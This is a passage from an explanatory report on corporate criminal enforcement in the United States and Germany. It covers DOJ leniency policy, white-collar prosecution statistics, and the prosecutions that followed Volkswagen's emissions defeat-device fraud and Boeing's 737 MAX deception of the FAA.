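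Yates required companies to provide information about individuals before they could be considered for leniency. Under the current policy, a company that reports early can use the same information to avoid prosecution altogether. If the manufacturer that gained $100 million by giving a regulator false test results reports the lie and qualifies for a declination, it has to give up the $100 million but pays no criminal fine. Apart from lawsuits and lost customers, it is no worse off than if it had been honest. Arlen and Kraakman warned against this and would have fined even a company that cooperated. The policy may still work if it leads companies to expose dishonest managers whom prosecutors would otherwise never find, but then most of the deterrence has to come from prosecuting those managers.

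In October 2026 the Department of Justice's new National Fraud Enforcement Division, which follows the same policy, announced a programme to encourage tips from whistleblowers (Appel, 2026, *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo*). Such tips can reach prosecutors even when senior managers would rather keep quiet. In December the department also told prosecutors how to judge compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI (Department of Justice, 2026).

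However, written policy doesn't fully determine how the department treats a company. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail*, published in November 2026, describes a pattern of interventions in pending corporate cases by Stanley Woodward, the department's third-ranking official. If companies think they can avoid charges by appealing to a senior official, they have less reason to give up their executives.

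### Did prosecutors charge more people?

Prosecutions of individuals for white-collar crime fell after 2015. The best long-run figures come from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University that obtains the department's case records through freedom of information law. The table combines counts from TRAC's *Corporate and White-Collar Prosecutions At All-Time Lows* (2020) and *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025). Fiscal years end on 30 September.

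| Fiscal year | Individuals | Businesses | Rule on naming individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10,097 | 65 | Before the memo |
| 2015 | 6,873 | 62 | Memo issued three weeks before year end |
| 2016 | 6,190 | 63 | Everyone involved |
| 2017 | 5,743 | 82 | Everyone involved |
| 2018 | 5,887 | 45 | Everyone involved |
| 2019 | 5,622 | 80 | "Substantially involved" from November 2018 |
| 2024 | 4,288 | 44 | Everyone involved |

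The number of individuals prosecuted fell by 18% between 2015 and 2019. Financial Advisor's *Trump Oversees All-Time Low in White Collar Crime Enforcement* names Rosenstein's change as one factor, but the timing doesn't fit well, because the decline began four years before his change. The decline was also steeper in the two years after Yates tightened the rule (16%) than in the year after Rosenstein loosened it (5%). A shortage of investigators is a more likely cause. The same article reports that the tax authority, which investigates many of these crimes, opened 36% fewer criminal investigations in 2019 than in 2015.

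These figures can't show that the memo failed, because prosecutions might have fallen further without it. They are also a poor measure of what Yates was trying to change. About 99% of white-collar defendants are individuals, but many are accused of offences such as identity theft, tax fraud or cheating a health programme, and have no connection with a large company. Ten more convictions of senior executives would barely alter the totals. Garrett's measure, the share of corporate settlements in which prosecutors also charge a person, is more relevant. The memo could also have changed how companies behave without producing more prosecutions, and researchers have tested that effect separately.

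The totals show how much effort the government puts into white-collar crime, and they have stayed low. From the first half of fiscal 2025, TRAC projected 3,862 prosecutions for the year. The projection was about right, since cases fell by 10% over the full year, according to Tomaso (2026), in *Texas’ top 10 white-collar crime cases of 2025*. The Economist's *There’s never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) counts 2,008 cases in the six months to March 2026, a pace that would bring the annual total to about half what it was 20 years earlier. By June the six-month average was 18% lower than a year earlier, according to TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026*.

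The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division's Fraud Section Announces Historic Year Accomplishments* (2026) gives a more favourable account, calling 2025 a record-setting year for the section, which handles complex fraud cases from Washington. Both accounts can be true, since the Fraud Section brings only a small share of the country's white-collar cases.

The department has shifted much of its effort to immigration. Morales and Armstrong (2026), in *Trump’s Justice Department Dropped 23,000 Criminal Investigations in Shift to Immigration*, found that white-collar investigations were among those it dropped in the first six months of Trump's second term, while it brought 32,000 new immigration cases. TRAC found that prosecutors filed charges in 24% of the white-collar cases investigators referred to them in the first half of fiscal 2025, down from between 30% and 50% in earlier years. A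 policy that spares companies in exchange for evidence against their managers deters little if prosecutors lack the time to use that evidence.

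## What happened to the people behind Volkswagen's emissions fraud?

Volkswagen's emissions fraud gave the Justice Department an early chance to apply the Yates memo to a large manufacturer. On the same day in January 2017, the department announced a settlement with the company and charges against six managers and employees. Yates said investigators had followed the evidence "from the showroom to the boardroom". The company pleaded guilty two months later. Only one of the six people has gone to prison in the United States. A German court is still trying former Volkswagen managers more than eleven years after the fraud came to light.

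### How the defeat device worked

In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, were about to take effect. The company planned to sell the cars as "clean diesel". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people running the project realised that they couldn't build an engine that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers, so they decided to cheat on the emissions tests.

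The official emissions test was easy for software to recognise because the car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software checked whether the car was following that sequence. If it was, the emissions controls worked fully. Otherwise, the software cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

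The American indictment describes a meeting at which staff disagreed about the project's direction. The head of engine development, who chaired the meeting, allegedly let the work go ahead knowing that the cars could pass only with the software. Volkswagen fitted the software to cars from the 2009 model year onwards and hid it from the Environmental Protection Agency when applying for permission to sell them. It sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

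Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail. Engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. They explained the problem and the device to two senior managers, who allegedly encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the engineers improved the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, partly from the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road and told regulators that the update would make the cars cleaner and more durable.

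### Eighteen months of false explanations

In March 2014 West Virginia University published measurements showing that the Volkswagen cars it tested gave off far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the work. The California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, worked with the federal agency to find out why, testing cars itself and asking Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions.

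For the next 18 months, Volkswagen employees answered with test results, data and presentations, blaming unintentional technical faults. The U.S. Department of Justice describes this as a strategy of disclosing as little as possible.

Misleading regulators exposed individuals to more serious charges than rigging the tests did. A defeat device is the work of many engineers, and some may not know what the company later tells the regulator. But in 2014 and 2015, employees who allegedly knew about the software told officials that something else was causing the high emissions. Prosecutors charged all six people in the indictment with conspiracy, but added wire fraud charges only for the four they linked to the false explanations. The other two, who had overseen the design of the software, had left their posts by the end of 2013.

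Volkswagen admitted to the device in September 2015, after the two agencies had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the emissions. On 18 September the federal agency made the violation public. Four days later, Volkswagen disclosed that about 11 million vehicles worldwide were affected. The company finally told the truth because it faced having no new diesel cars to sell, which would have cost it money immediately, while a fine or a prison sentence was still only a possibility.

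### What the company paid

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in Detroit to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice by destroying documents, and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. The company paid $4.3 billion, of which $2.8 billion was a criminal penalty and $1.5 billion settled the government's civil claims. It also accepted three years of probation and an outside monitor, and promised to help prosecute the individuals responsible. The agreement came sixteen months after the public accusation.

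German prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018. Only €5 million of that was punishment, and the rest recovered what the company had gained from the fraud. The money went to the state of Lower Saxony, a large Volkswagen shareholder with about 20% of the votes.

Compensation and repairs cost much more than the penalties. By the end of 2020 the fraud had cost the group about €32.2 billion, according to *Urteil II ZR 154/23* (2025), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In the United States alone, Volkswagen paid more than $20 billion in penalties and compensation, or about $34,000 for each car with the device, which was more than the price of a new Volkswagen Jetta.

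The fraud was financially disastrous for Volkswagen, but the people planning it in 2006 had little reason to expect it to cost so much. In 1998, seven makers of diesel truck engines had paid a combined $83.4 million in civil penalties for software that weakened emissions controls on the highway. Suppose Volkswagen's engineers had expected a penalty of $100 million and a 10% chance of getting caught. The expected penalty would have been $10 million, or about $17 for each car that the company went on to sell in the United States. A fine can deter only if the people making the decision expect it. Carmakers now know what happened to Volkswagen, so the threat of a similar fine should deter them more.

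### Whom American prosecutors could reach

The main convictions of individuals were two in Detroit, one in Munich and four in Braunschweig. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reports the Braunschweig sentences, which are not final.

| Role at the time | Court | Date | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer (James Liang) | Detroit | August 2017 | 40 months in prison |
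| Manager of the US environmental office (Oliver Schmidt) | Detroit | December 2017 | Seven years in prison |
| Chief executive of Audi (Rupert Stadler) | Munich | June 2023 | One year and nine months, suspended, and a payment of €1.1 million |
| Head of diesel engine development | Braunschweig | May 2025 | Four years and six months in prison |
| Head of drive electronics | Braunschweig | May 2025 | Two years and seven months in prison |
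| Department head | Braunschweig | May 2025 | One year and ten months, suspended |
| Member of the Volkswagen brand's development board | Braunschweig | May 2025 | One year and three months, suspended |

Liang had helped develop the device in Germany and then moved to California to work on the cars there. He pleaded guilty in September 2016 and helped the investigators. Schmidt ran the Michigan office that dealt with American regulators until February 2015, when he returned to Germany to work for the head of development. Agents arrested him in Miami in January 2017 during a visit to the United States. He pleaded guilty that summer, and the judge sentenced him that December.

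American prosecutors believed that the other five people in the January 2017 indictment were living in Germany. The German constitution forbids extraditing German citizens, except to other European Union countries or an international court. A German manager charged in the United States is therefore safe from an American prison while in Germany, but risks arrest when traveling abroad. Schmidt was neither the most senior of the six nor an inventor of the software, but he served time because he went to Florida, where he could be arrested.

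This makes long American sentences less of a deterrent to managers abroad. Seven years in prison is a severe threat to someone who lives in Michigan, but an engineer in Wolfsburg could have made serving it very unlikely by staying out of the United States. Volkswagen had a subsidiary, dealers and customers in the United States, and could not go on selling cars there while ignoring an American court. Punishing the company therefore has a large practical advantage when the deception crosses a border.

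Extradition would matter less if German prosecutors had brought the same case as the American ones, but their case is different. The American charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States was directly about deceiving the regulators. Fraud in German law is an offence against property, so somebody must have lost money because of the deception. The German cases are therefore mainly about customers who paid more for their cars than the cars were worth. Someone convicted in Braunschweig may also have lied to a regulator, but the sentence is for cheating buyers. If a company's lie to an agency cost no customer any money, German prosecutors would have much less to charge.

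### Eleven years of trials in Braunschweig

The first large trial in Braunschweig opened in September 2021, after pandemic delays, and lasted almost four years. Prosecutors asked for prison sentences of two to four years, suspended for only one of the four defendants. The defence asked for three acquittals and a warning. The court gave the head of diesel engine development a harsher sentence than prosecutors had requested, but it was more lenient overall because it suspended two of the four sentences.

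All four convictions are under appeal, and the four see themselves as scapegoats. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* reported in November 2026 that no decision was in sight, so neither of the men sentenced to prison is likely to start his term soon.

Two more trials began in November 2025 and April 2026 and are still running. The fourth case started with eleven suspects, but prosecutors dropped the proceedings against eight in return for payments, which German law allows without a finding of guilt. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*, one of the eight was reportedly a former head of Volkswagen's American business, who avoided a public trial by paying €48,500. When the trial of the other three was due to open on 2 November 2026, one defendant stayed away on health grounds. The judge rejected the excuse but had to adjourn before prosecutors could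 read the charges.

The fifth and probably last large trial opened on 24 November 2026 with six defendants. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports that the court had dropped the case against a seventh, subject to conditions. Prosecutors accuse the six, among other things, of knowing about the device and failing to stop the company from making and selling more than nine million of the cars. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearing dates, the last in December 2028. Half of the 18 people originally accused in the fourth and fifth cases are no longer defendants in them and did not receive a verdict.

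Some of this delay comes from what prosecutors must prove. A charge of failing to stop the sales depends on what each defendant knew and when, so the court has to reconstruct meetings and conversations from more than a decade ago. Witnesses may have forgotten them or may be protecting themselves. Braunschweig prosecutors have opened 34 cases over allegedly false testimony in the diesel proceedings, and those accused include a defendant in the fourth trial. The American cases against Liang and Schmidt moved faster because both men pleaded guilty and there was no trial.

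Delay weakens the threat of punishment even when the punishment eventually comes. The engineers chose to cheat in 2006, and the first Braunschweig verdict came 19 years later. If a person discounts the future by 5% a year, a punishment 19 years away carries about 40% as much weight as an immediate one. Delay weakens the threat further for someone close to retirement, who may fall ill or die before the verdict. Two men indicted in January 2017 were in their late sixties.

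A long case is also a punishment in itself, because defendants spend years in court and may struggle to find other work. This probably deters some people, but innocent defendants go through it too, so a manager can't avoid it merely by being honest. An innocent defendant may even pay to end the case early, as a guilty one would.

### The chief executives

Stadler is the most senior manager convicted over the fraud. He ran Audi, whose engineers were also involved, from 2007 to 2018, and sat on the Volkswagen group's management board from 2010. Abendzeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) reports that the Munich court convicted him of fraud in 2023. He had spent about four months in custody in 2018 while prosecutors investigated. At the trial he first denied the charge, then confessed in return for a suspended sentence. He admitted letting dealers keep selling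 affected cars after the scandal broke, when he should have realised that the engines might be rigged. He did not admit to ordering the device or misleading American regulators.

Martin Winterkorn was chief executive of Volkswagen from 2007 until he resigned in September 2015. In May 2018 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment charging him with conspiracy and wire fraud. It alleged that subordinates had told him about the cheating in May 2014 and again in July 2015, and that he had agreed to continue deceiving American regulators. Germany won't extradite him, so no court has heard these charges.

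German prosecutors brought three accusations of their own:

- **Fraud.** He allegedly allowed Volkswagen to go on selling the cars to customers who didn't know about the device.
- **Market manipulation.** He allegedly failed to warn investors in time about the cost the company was facing.
- **False testimony.** He allegedly lied in 2017 to a parliamentary committee about when he had learned of the device.

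The alleged victims in the case against Winterkorn are car buyers, investors and parliament, so even a conviction on all three counts would not have settled whether he helped to deceive the American agencies. He denies any criminal responsibility. Connor reports that prosecutors said in court that he had known about the illegal software since May 2014, well before the date he has acknowledged.

Winterkorn was due to stand trial with the four managers in September 2021, but the court separated his case because of his health. His own trial opened in September 2024. He had an accident after a few days of hearings, and in July 2025 the court provisionally ended the case because he was unfit to stand trial. It can resume if he recovers. By November 2026, when Winterkorn was 79, it had not resumed, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung reported that it was unclear whether it ever would.

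The two most senior people convicted, Stadler and the member of the Volkswagen brand's development board, received suspended sentences. Below that level, sentences did not follow rank. Schmidt, a manager, got a longer term than Liang, an engineer, and in Braunschweig the head of diesel engine development got the longest term of the four. The leniency at the top doesn't prove that the courts favored senior people, though those who call themselves scapegoats can point to it. Someone who designs a device has done more than someone who learns of it later and fails to act. Stadler's confession also counted in his favor, and illness halted Winterkorn's trial.

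A board member can cancel a dishonest project with a single decision, which an engineer usually can't, so credibly threatening board members with prison should prevent more deception than threatening engineers. The Volkswagen cases suggest that a board member's risk of prison is small, and for deterrence that matters more than the reason for it. The evidence against junior staff lies in their designs and emails, while the evidence against a chief executive may be a disputed conversation or a memo he can say he never read. Volkswagen's promise to cooperate with American prosecutors did not remove this problem of evidence.

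### How much the executives paid back

Volkswagen also sought money from its former managers. Its supervisory board, which oversees the management board, had a law firm investigate who was responsible. In June 2021 Volkswagen settled with Winterkorn for €11.2 million and Stadler for €4.1 million. The group's liability insurers agreed to pay about €270 million more.

Winterkorn earned about €15 million a year between 2012 and 2014, so his share was roughly nine months' pay. Stadler's share was about a year of his own pay. According to the Bundesgerichtshof, Stadler was to pay his whole share, and Winterkorn part of his, by giving up claims against Volkswagen and Audi rather than in cash. In return, the company would have dropped its claims against both men over the affair, and it undertook to protect them, under certain conditions, from claims by others.

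The two executives' payments together came to about 0.05% of what the fraud had cost the group by the end of 2020. The insurers paid far more, but under policies that the company had bought. Volkswagen had accused both men of carelessness rather than deliberate wrongdoing, which may well have been all it could prove. This also suited everyone in the negotiations, since insurers can usually refuse to cover deliberate fraud.

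The insurers' agreement protected many more people than the two who were paying. Volkswagen promised never to pursue any current or former member of its management board, or anyone else covered by the policy, over the affair. A manager whose part in the fraud was still unknown would have been safe from a claim by the company.

More than 99% of the votes at the 2021 shareholders' meeting were in favour of the settlement. Three shareholders held about 90% of the votes, but it would have passed easily without them. A quick and certain payment of more than €280 million was more attractive than years of public litigation against two men who could never have covered the loss. The settlement did more to recover money than to deter future managers.

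Investor associations challenged the votes, and in September 2025 the Federal Court of Justice largely sided with them. It annulled the approval of the insurers' agreement because the meeting notice had not properly stated what shareholders were voting on. It sent the votes on the two executives back to the appeal court in Celle because, according to Insurance Journal (2025), Volkswagen had not allowed questions about the two men's assets.

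*Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (Knauth, 2026) reports that the Celle court declared the shareholders' approval of Stadler's €4.1 million settlement invalid in October 2026. The settlement is 1.4% of the roughly €300 million in damage attributed to him. Volkswagen had explained the low figure by saying that he could not afford more. The judges found that the company's answers at the shareholders' meeting had not shown how much of a claim his assets could cover, or made clear that the supervisory board itself might not know.

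The ruling is not final, because Volkswagen can still ask the Federal Court of Justice to hear an appeal. The Celle court has not yet decided on Winterkorn's settlement. In 2026, Volkswagen's shareholders approved a new agreement with insurers, worth about €278 million, and confirmed the deal with Winterkorn. An investors' association has challenged both votes in court, again over missing information (Fiedler, 2026, *VW-Vergleich vor Gericht*).

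The executives may still not have to pay more. The Federal Court of Justice held that judges should normally review only whether the shareholders' vote on such a settlement was an abuse, not whether the settlement is adequate. If Volkswagen tells its shareholders what Stadler owns, they can still accept €4.1 million.

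## Why was Boeing's chief technical pilot acquitted after the company had paid?

American prosecutors couldn't reach most of the Volkswagen managers they charged. They could reach Mark Forkner, the Boeing employee they accused, because he lived in Texas. Boeing had already admitted deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about its 737 MAX airliner and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. A jury still acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecutors charged over the aircraft.

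### Why pilot training mattered to Boeing

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. The new engines were larger than the previous 737's and changed how the aircraft handled. In a sharp, high-speed turn, the nose tended to rise. Airline pilots would hardly ever make such a turn, but the aircraft had to handle it properly to win FAA approval. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushes the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail.

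Two separate FAA groups had to assess the aircraft. One decided whether it was safe to fly, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 would need. Pilots could finish "Level B" training in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" training required a full flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and pilots couldn't fly passengers until they finished.

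Cheap training was one of the MAX's main attractions for airlines that already flew 737s. Simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to the Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth jury finds former Boeing test pilot not guilty*. Prosecutors said Boeing would also have owed airlines tens of millions of dollars in penalties, Koenig reports in *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Forkner felt this pressure, writing in 2014 that if Boeing lost Level B training, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders".

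In June 2015 Forkner and others told the training group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn, at roughly 60% to 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing's engineers later extended it down to 20%, including speeds around take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA's safety group about the change but not the training group, which provisionally chose Level B in August 2016. The training group's final report, in July 2017, kept Level B and left out MCAS, so airlines' manuals left it out too. Faulty sensor readings later led MCAS to push down the noses of two of the aircraft, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

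### What Boeing admitted and what it paid

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and settled the case the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deliberately hidden the expansion of MCAS from the training group. Technical pilots worked in simulators and advised the FAA on training and manuals. The two were Forkner, who led the team, and his deputy.

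Prosecutors didn't require an outside monitor, partly because they accepted that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. Boeing also stressed how few people were involved, saying in a statement quoted by Inside Defense that the agreement was based on "the conduct of two former Boeing employees".

The $2.5 billion consisted mostly of compensation:

| Payment | Amount | Share of total |
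|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 10% |
| Compensation to airlines for the grounding of the MAX | $1,770 million | 70% |
| Fund for the families of crash victims | $500 million | 20% |

Some of this wasn't new money, because payments that Boeing had already made to airlines counted towards the $1.77 billion.

The fine equalled Boeing's estimate of what simulator training would cost it, so it only took back the gain from the deception. Prosecutors could have asked for twice as much under the sentencing guidelines but chose the bottom of the range. Boeing also paid about nine times as much in compensation, which it owed because aircraft had crashed and regulators had grounded the fleet. The deception would have cost the company far less if someone had discovered it before any accident.

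The fine also didn't account for the deaths. Prosecutors said they couldn't prove beyond reasonable doubt that the deception had caused the crashes, so they based the maximum fine on twice Boeing's gain rather than twice the loss. If a jury had found that the deception caused the airlines' losses, doubling the $1.77 billion alone would have raised the maximum to about $3.5 billion. Judge Reed O'Connor, who handled both Boeing's case and Forkner's, ruled in October 2022 that the deception had directly harmed the crash victims, but he used the lower standard of proof for victims' rights.

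### The case against Forkner

The settlement protected Boeing but not its employees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud* reports that a grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud. Two of the six charges were dropped before the trial, leaving only wire fraud, according to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*.

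Lying to the FAA was not enough for that charge, so prosecutors argued that Forkner had also deceived Southwest Airlines and American Airlines, which had paid for the aircraft without knowing about the change to MCAS.

The main evidence was a set of messages between Forkner and his deputy on 15 November 2016. Forkner had been using a simulator and reported that MCAS was "running rampant" at low speed. He added that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The deputy replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them about the change.

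Prosecutors accepted that Forkner had committed no crime up to that point, because he had believed what he told the FAA. Their case depended on what he did next. A week later, Boeing sent the training group comments on the group's draft report. In them, Forkner proposed deleting a reference to MCAS on the grounds that it operated outside normal flying conditions. He repeated the request in January 2017. If he knew by then that MCAS could activate at low speed, he was misleading the FAA.

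Two witnesses tried to supply the missing evidence. David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that he confirmed the change when Forkner phoned him after the simulator session. Stacey Klein, Forkner's contact in the training group, testified that "he lied." She said Forkner never told her about the change and kept assuring her that pilots would not encounter the conditions that set off MCAS.

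The defence said that Boeing's engineers had never told Forkner about the expansion and that he learned of it only after the first crash. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, an account from the Seattle Times, describes how his lawyers answered the prosecution's evidence:

- **The messages.** Barry St. Germain, a Boeing test pilot and the only defence witness, testified that Forkner had reported a simulator malfunction that day. He said he had looked into it and had the fault fixed, and that the real MCAS could not have activated in the conditions Forkner was simulating.
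- **The phone call.** Nobody produced an email, text or note showing that Loffing and Forkner had spoken.
- **The paperwork.** Boeing's engineers kept sending Forkner's team a document that still described the old version of MCAS.

Forkner's messages still count against him, because someone who thought the simulator was broken had no obvious reason to say he had lied to regulators. But he may have believed at first that MCAS had changed and later accepted that he had seen a fault. Prosecutors had to rule out that possibility, and they had little evidence besides the messages and Loffing's memory of a call about five years earlier.

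The jury acquitted Forkner of all four counts on 23 March 2022. Most reports say it deliberated for less than two hours, though Courthouse News says less than one. Forkner did not testify. His lawyers called him a scapegoat for Boeing and FAA officials, and at least one juror seems to have partly agreed. Godlewski, in *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case*, quotes the juror's view that the affair was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

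### How Boeing could admit to a lie that a jury didn't find

A company's confession doesn't bind an employee who never signed it. Boeing had good reasons to sign whether or not Forkner had lied. A conviction could have threatened its government work as a major defence contractor. Admitting the facts also let it avoid a trial, and the account it agreed to blamed two former employees and cleared its senior managers. Forkner gained nothing from that agreement and faced prison, so he had good reason to make prosecutors prove their case.

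The charges were different too. Boeing was charged with conspiracy, which fitted a lie to the FAA better than the charges against Forkner did. This probably didn't decide the trial. The main question was whether Forkner knew that MCAS had changed, and prosecutors would have had to prove that he knew under a conspiracy charge as well.

An acquittal also doesn't establish that the accused told the truth. Jurors who thought Forkner had probably lied still had to acquit him if they had a reasonable doubt. Richard Reed, a former FAA engineer who had worked on certifying the MAX, told the Seattle Times that Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but that he agreed with the verdict.

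Even so, the verdict casts doubt on Boeing's confession. Boeing was guilty only if its employees were, and the only conspirators it identified were Forkner and his deputy. If Forkner didn't know about the change, it is hard to see how the two could have conspired. Boeing (2024) used this weakness when it told the court that prosecutors might struggle to corroborate the facts it had admitted.

Judge O'Connor called the claimed risk of losing at trial "unserious" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime. He saw no conflict with the acquittal, since Forkner had argued that he was a scapegoat for Boeing's corporate culture, and the judge thought the case against Boeing was about that culture. The confession would certainly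 have made Boeing easier to convict, but its wording doesn't fit his explanation well, because Boeing had admitted to deliberate deception by two pilots, and prosecutors had agreed that the problem was not pervasive.

### How Boeing avoided a conviction

Boeing's three-year agreement was due to expire on 7 January 2024. Two days earlier, a panel covering an unused door came off a 737 MAX in flight, on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. The Justice Department told the court in May that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing accepted responsibility for the accident but argued that a manufacturing fault didn't show a failure to control fraud.

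In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original conspiracy charge. It would have paid a second penalty of $243.6 million, spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accepted an outside monitor for three years. Judge O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

The families had wanted a trial, but the department gave up on a conviction. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed on 29 May, Boeing again admitted that its conduct was a crime, but prosecutors agreed to drop the charge. The financial terms were close to those of the failed plea deal, with another $444.5 million for the families. A consultant chosen by Boeing replaced the monitor.

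These terms add up to about $1.1 billion, but only $243.6 million was a new fine. Boeing will spend the $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes, and can count anything it has spent since July 2024 toward that sum. With the 2021 penalty, its criminal fines total $487.2 million, twice what it expected to save on training. By Becker's reasoning, a fine of that size deters only a company that thinks it has at least an even chance of getting caught.

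O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with the objecting families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He held that a judge can't refuse to dismiss a charge merely for disagreeing with prosecutors about the public interest. To refuse, he would have needed evidence of bad faith, such as a bribe.

Some of the families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Texas, ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* on 31 March 2026. It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had released the government from it. It also held that it had no power to review the merits of O'Connor's decision to dismiss the case.

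The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, had a reasonable complaint about the first point. O'Connor had found in 2022 that the department violated the families' rights by negotiating the 2021 agreement without consulting them. Cassell writes in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the appeals court told the families in 2023 that it was too early for a remedy, and in 2026 that it was too late. In April they asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets companies exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026). The court refused in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

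The journalist Matt Ryan reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (2026) that the new victims' fund was ready to start paying by September 2026. Each victim's estate gets an equal share of about $1.28 million.

Boeing's senior managers have faced only civil claims. In 2022 its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle the Securities and Exchange Commission's accusations that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety. Boeing paid $200 million, and neither admitted wrongdoing. The directors settled a shareholder suit for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Another suit, over the problems that led to the door panel accident, failed in Delaware in August 2026, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

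### Wrong defendant, weak evidence or divided knowledge

Critics say the Justice Department prosecuted the wrong person. The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* faults the department for targeting a fairly mid-level employee while senior officers and directors escaped. Forkner wasn't the person most responsible for the crashes. The main cause was the design of MCAS, which allowed a single faulty sensor to activate the system, and he was not an engineer.

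Prosecutors charged Forkner with deceiving the FAA about training, which was his job to discuss with the agency. To charge someone more senior, they would have needed evidence that this person knew the FAA's training group had the wrong information. Managers clearly wanted the cheaper Level B training, and Forkner wrote that they had directed his team not to create differences from the older 737. But pressing for cheaper training isn't a crime unless the managers also meant the FAA to be misled.

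The families believed that prosecutors had drawn the case too narrowly. In *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts*, Naoise Connolly Ryan (2024), on behalf of a group of families, asked the court to add to what Boeing had admitted. Boeing replied that the additions came from a congressional report, unproven regulatory allegations and selected documents from civil lawsuits, and that no court had established them. The objection was fair, but the finding that cleared senior management came from a negotiated settlement and had not been tested in court either.

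The evidence against Forkner was weak. Legal experts called the case thin in Law360's *Ex-Boeing Pilot's Acquittal In 737 Max Trial A DOJ Flop* (2022), and it looked even weaker after the trial. According to Boeing's filing, O'Connor said in August 2022 that the FAA official Forkner had supposedly deceived was not a credible witness. One reason was that she had chosen not to attend meetings where Boeing staff briefed the FAA on everything MCAS could do.

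Those meetings also support the juror's explanation that communication had failed. Boeing's engineers knew that MCAS had changed and told the FAA's safety group, but they may not have known what the FAA's training group still believed. Forkner knew what the training group believed but, by his own account, didn't know that MCAS had changed. Communication failed within the FAA too, since its safety group knew about the change and its training group didn't. If Forkner's account is true, perhaps nobody at Boeing knew both facts, in which case nobody there could have meant to deceive the FAA about them.

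Loffing's testimony contradicts that account. If the phone call took place as he described it, Forkner knew both facts from late 2016. The division of knowledge helps explain why the evidence was weak, but it doesn't prove that everyone was innocent. Prosecutors had to prove when one person learned what the engineers knew, and they had one witness to an unrecorded call. That difficulty explains the acquittal better than the choice of defendant does, because a case against a more senior manager would have needed the same kind of proof about someone further from the conversations with the FAA.

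If Boeing had not confessed, prosecutors might have had to rely on the collective knowledge doctrine against the company, which is a weak basis for a charge that requires intent.

A large company can therefore mislead a regulator without leaving enough evidence to convict anyone, even if nobody planned it that way, because important calls go unrecorded and documents go out of date. By the time of the 2021 settlement, Boeing had tried to address this problem with changes that convicting Forkner would not have brought about. It had put its engineers and technical pilots under the same chief engineer and introduced rules and training on how the pilots communicate with regulators.

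## Does the threat of personal punishment deter better than a fine?

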